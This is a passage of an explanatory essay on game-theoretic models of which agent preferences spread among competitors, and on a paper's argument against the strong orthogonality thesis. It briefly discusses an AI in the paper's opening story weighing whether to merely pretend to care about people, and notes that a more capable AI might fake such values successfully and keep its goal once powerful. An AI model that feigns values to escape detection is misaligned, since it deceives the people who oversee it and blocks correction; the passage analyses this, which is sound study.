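In one of their examples, partners do best by taking different roles, one worth 4 and the other 2. Some agents always insist on the better role. A selfish agent paired with one of these gets 2, so it leaves, finds another selfish agent and takes turns in the better role, averaging 3. An agent that cares only about the pair's total would have no reason to leave, since the total is 6 either way.

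Wang and Wu identify two kinds of preferences that never do worse than a competitor when everyone can see everyone's type:

- **Morally constrained selfishness.** The agent first wants the pair to get the highest possible total, and among the ways of doing so it prefers the one that is best for itself.
- **Parochial efficiency.** The agent values the pair's total, but only when its partner has the same preferences as it does.

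If types are hidden, only parochial agents keep their advantage. A morally constrained agent with a poor partner may hesitate to leave, because the next partner could be a different type and behave badly. A parochial agent gets no value from other types, so it loses nothing by trying a new partner.

These results weaken the case for convergence on a single goal, since two quite different utility functions can both succeed, and Wang and Wu note that others may too. They also suggest that winning agents would not devote themselves to pleasing everyone. But they give a paperclip agent little reassurance. The model's payoffs determine which types spread, so they correspond to resources, and neither successful type values paperclips.

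### What this does to the orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated the orthogonality thesis in 2012. It holds that more or less any combination of intelligence and final goal is possible "in principle". The paper that introduced Alice distinguishes a strong version, in which more or less any such combination is possible in any given environment, from a weak version, in which each combination is possible in some environment.

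An agent that dominates its surroundings can have any level of intelligence and still want only paperclips, so the weak version stands. An agent with a few rivals that it can't ignore will probably change its goal somewhat. How it changes its goal depends on how well it understands game theory, and therefore on its intelligence. In a hyper-competitive environment, a highly intelligent agent that cared mainly about paperclips would not last. The paper concludes that the strong version is false.

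An intelligent agent devoted to paperclips could exist among fierce rivals, at least for a while, so the argument shows that this combination of intelligence and goal is unstable there rather than impossible. The argument also doesn't show that smarter agents change their goals more. In the paper's opening story, the AI considers merely pretending to care about people, but decides against it because it would probably get caught at its current level of intelligence. A more capable AI might have pretended successfully and kept its original goal.

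Bostrom's wording, with its "in principle", is also closer to the weak version. Those who worry about a powerful AI with a pointless goal mostly have in mind one that no longer has to care what others think of it, and the paper agrees that the thesis applies in that environment. The argument also implies that such an agent's goal may depend on its history. If the agent needed others' trust while it was weak, and really changed its goal to get it, it will keep protecting the new goal after it has become more powerful than all of them.
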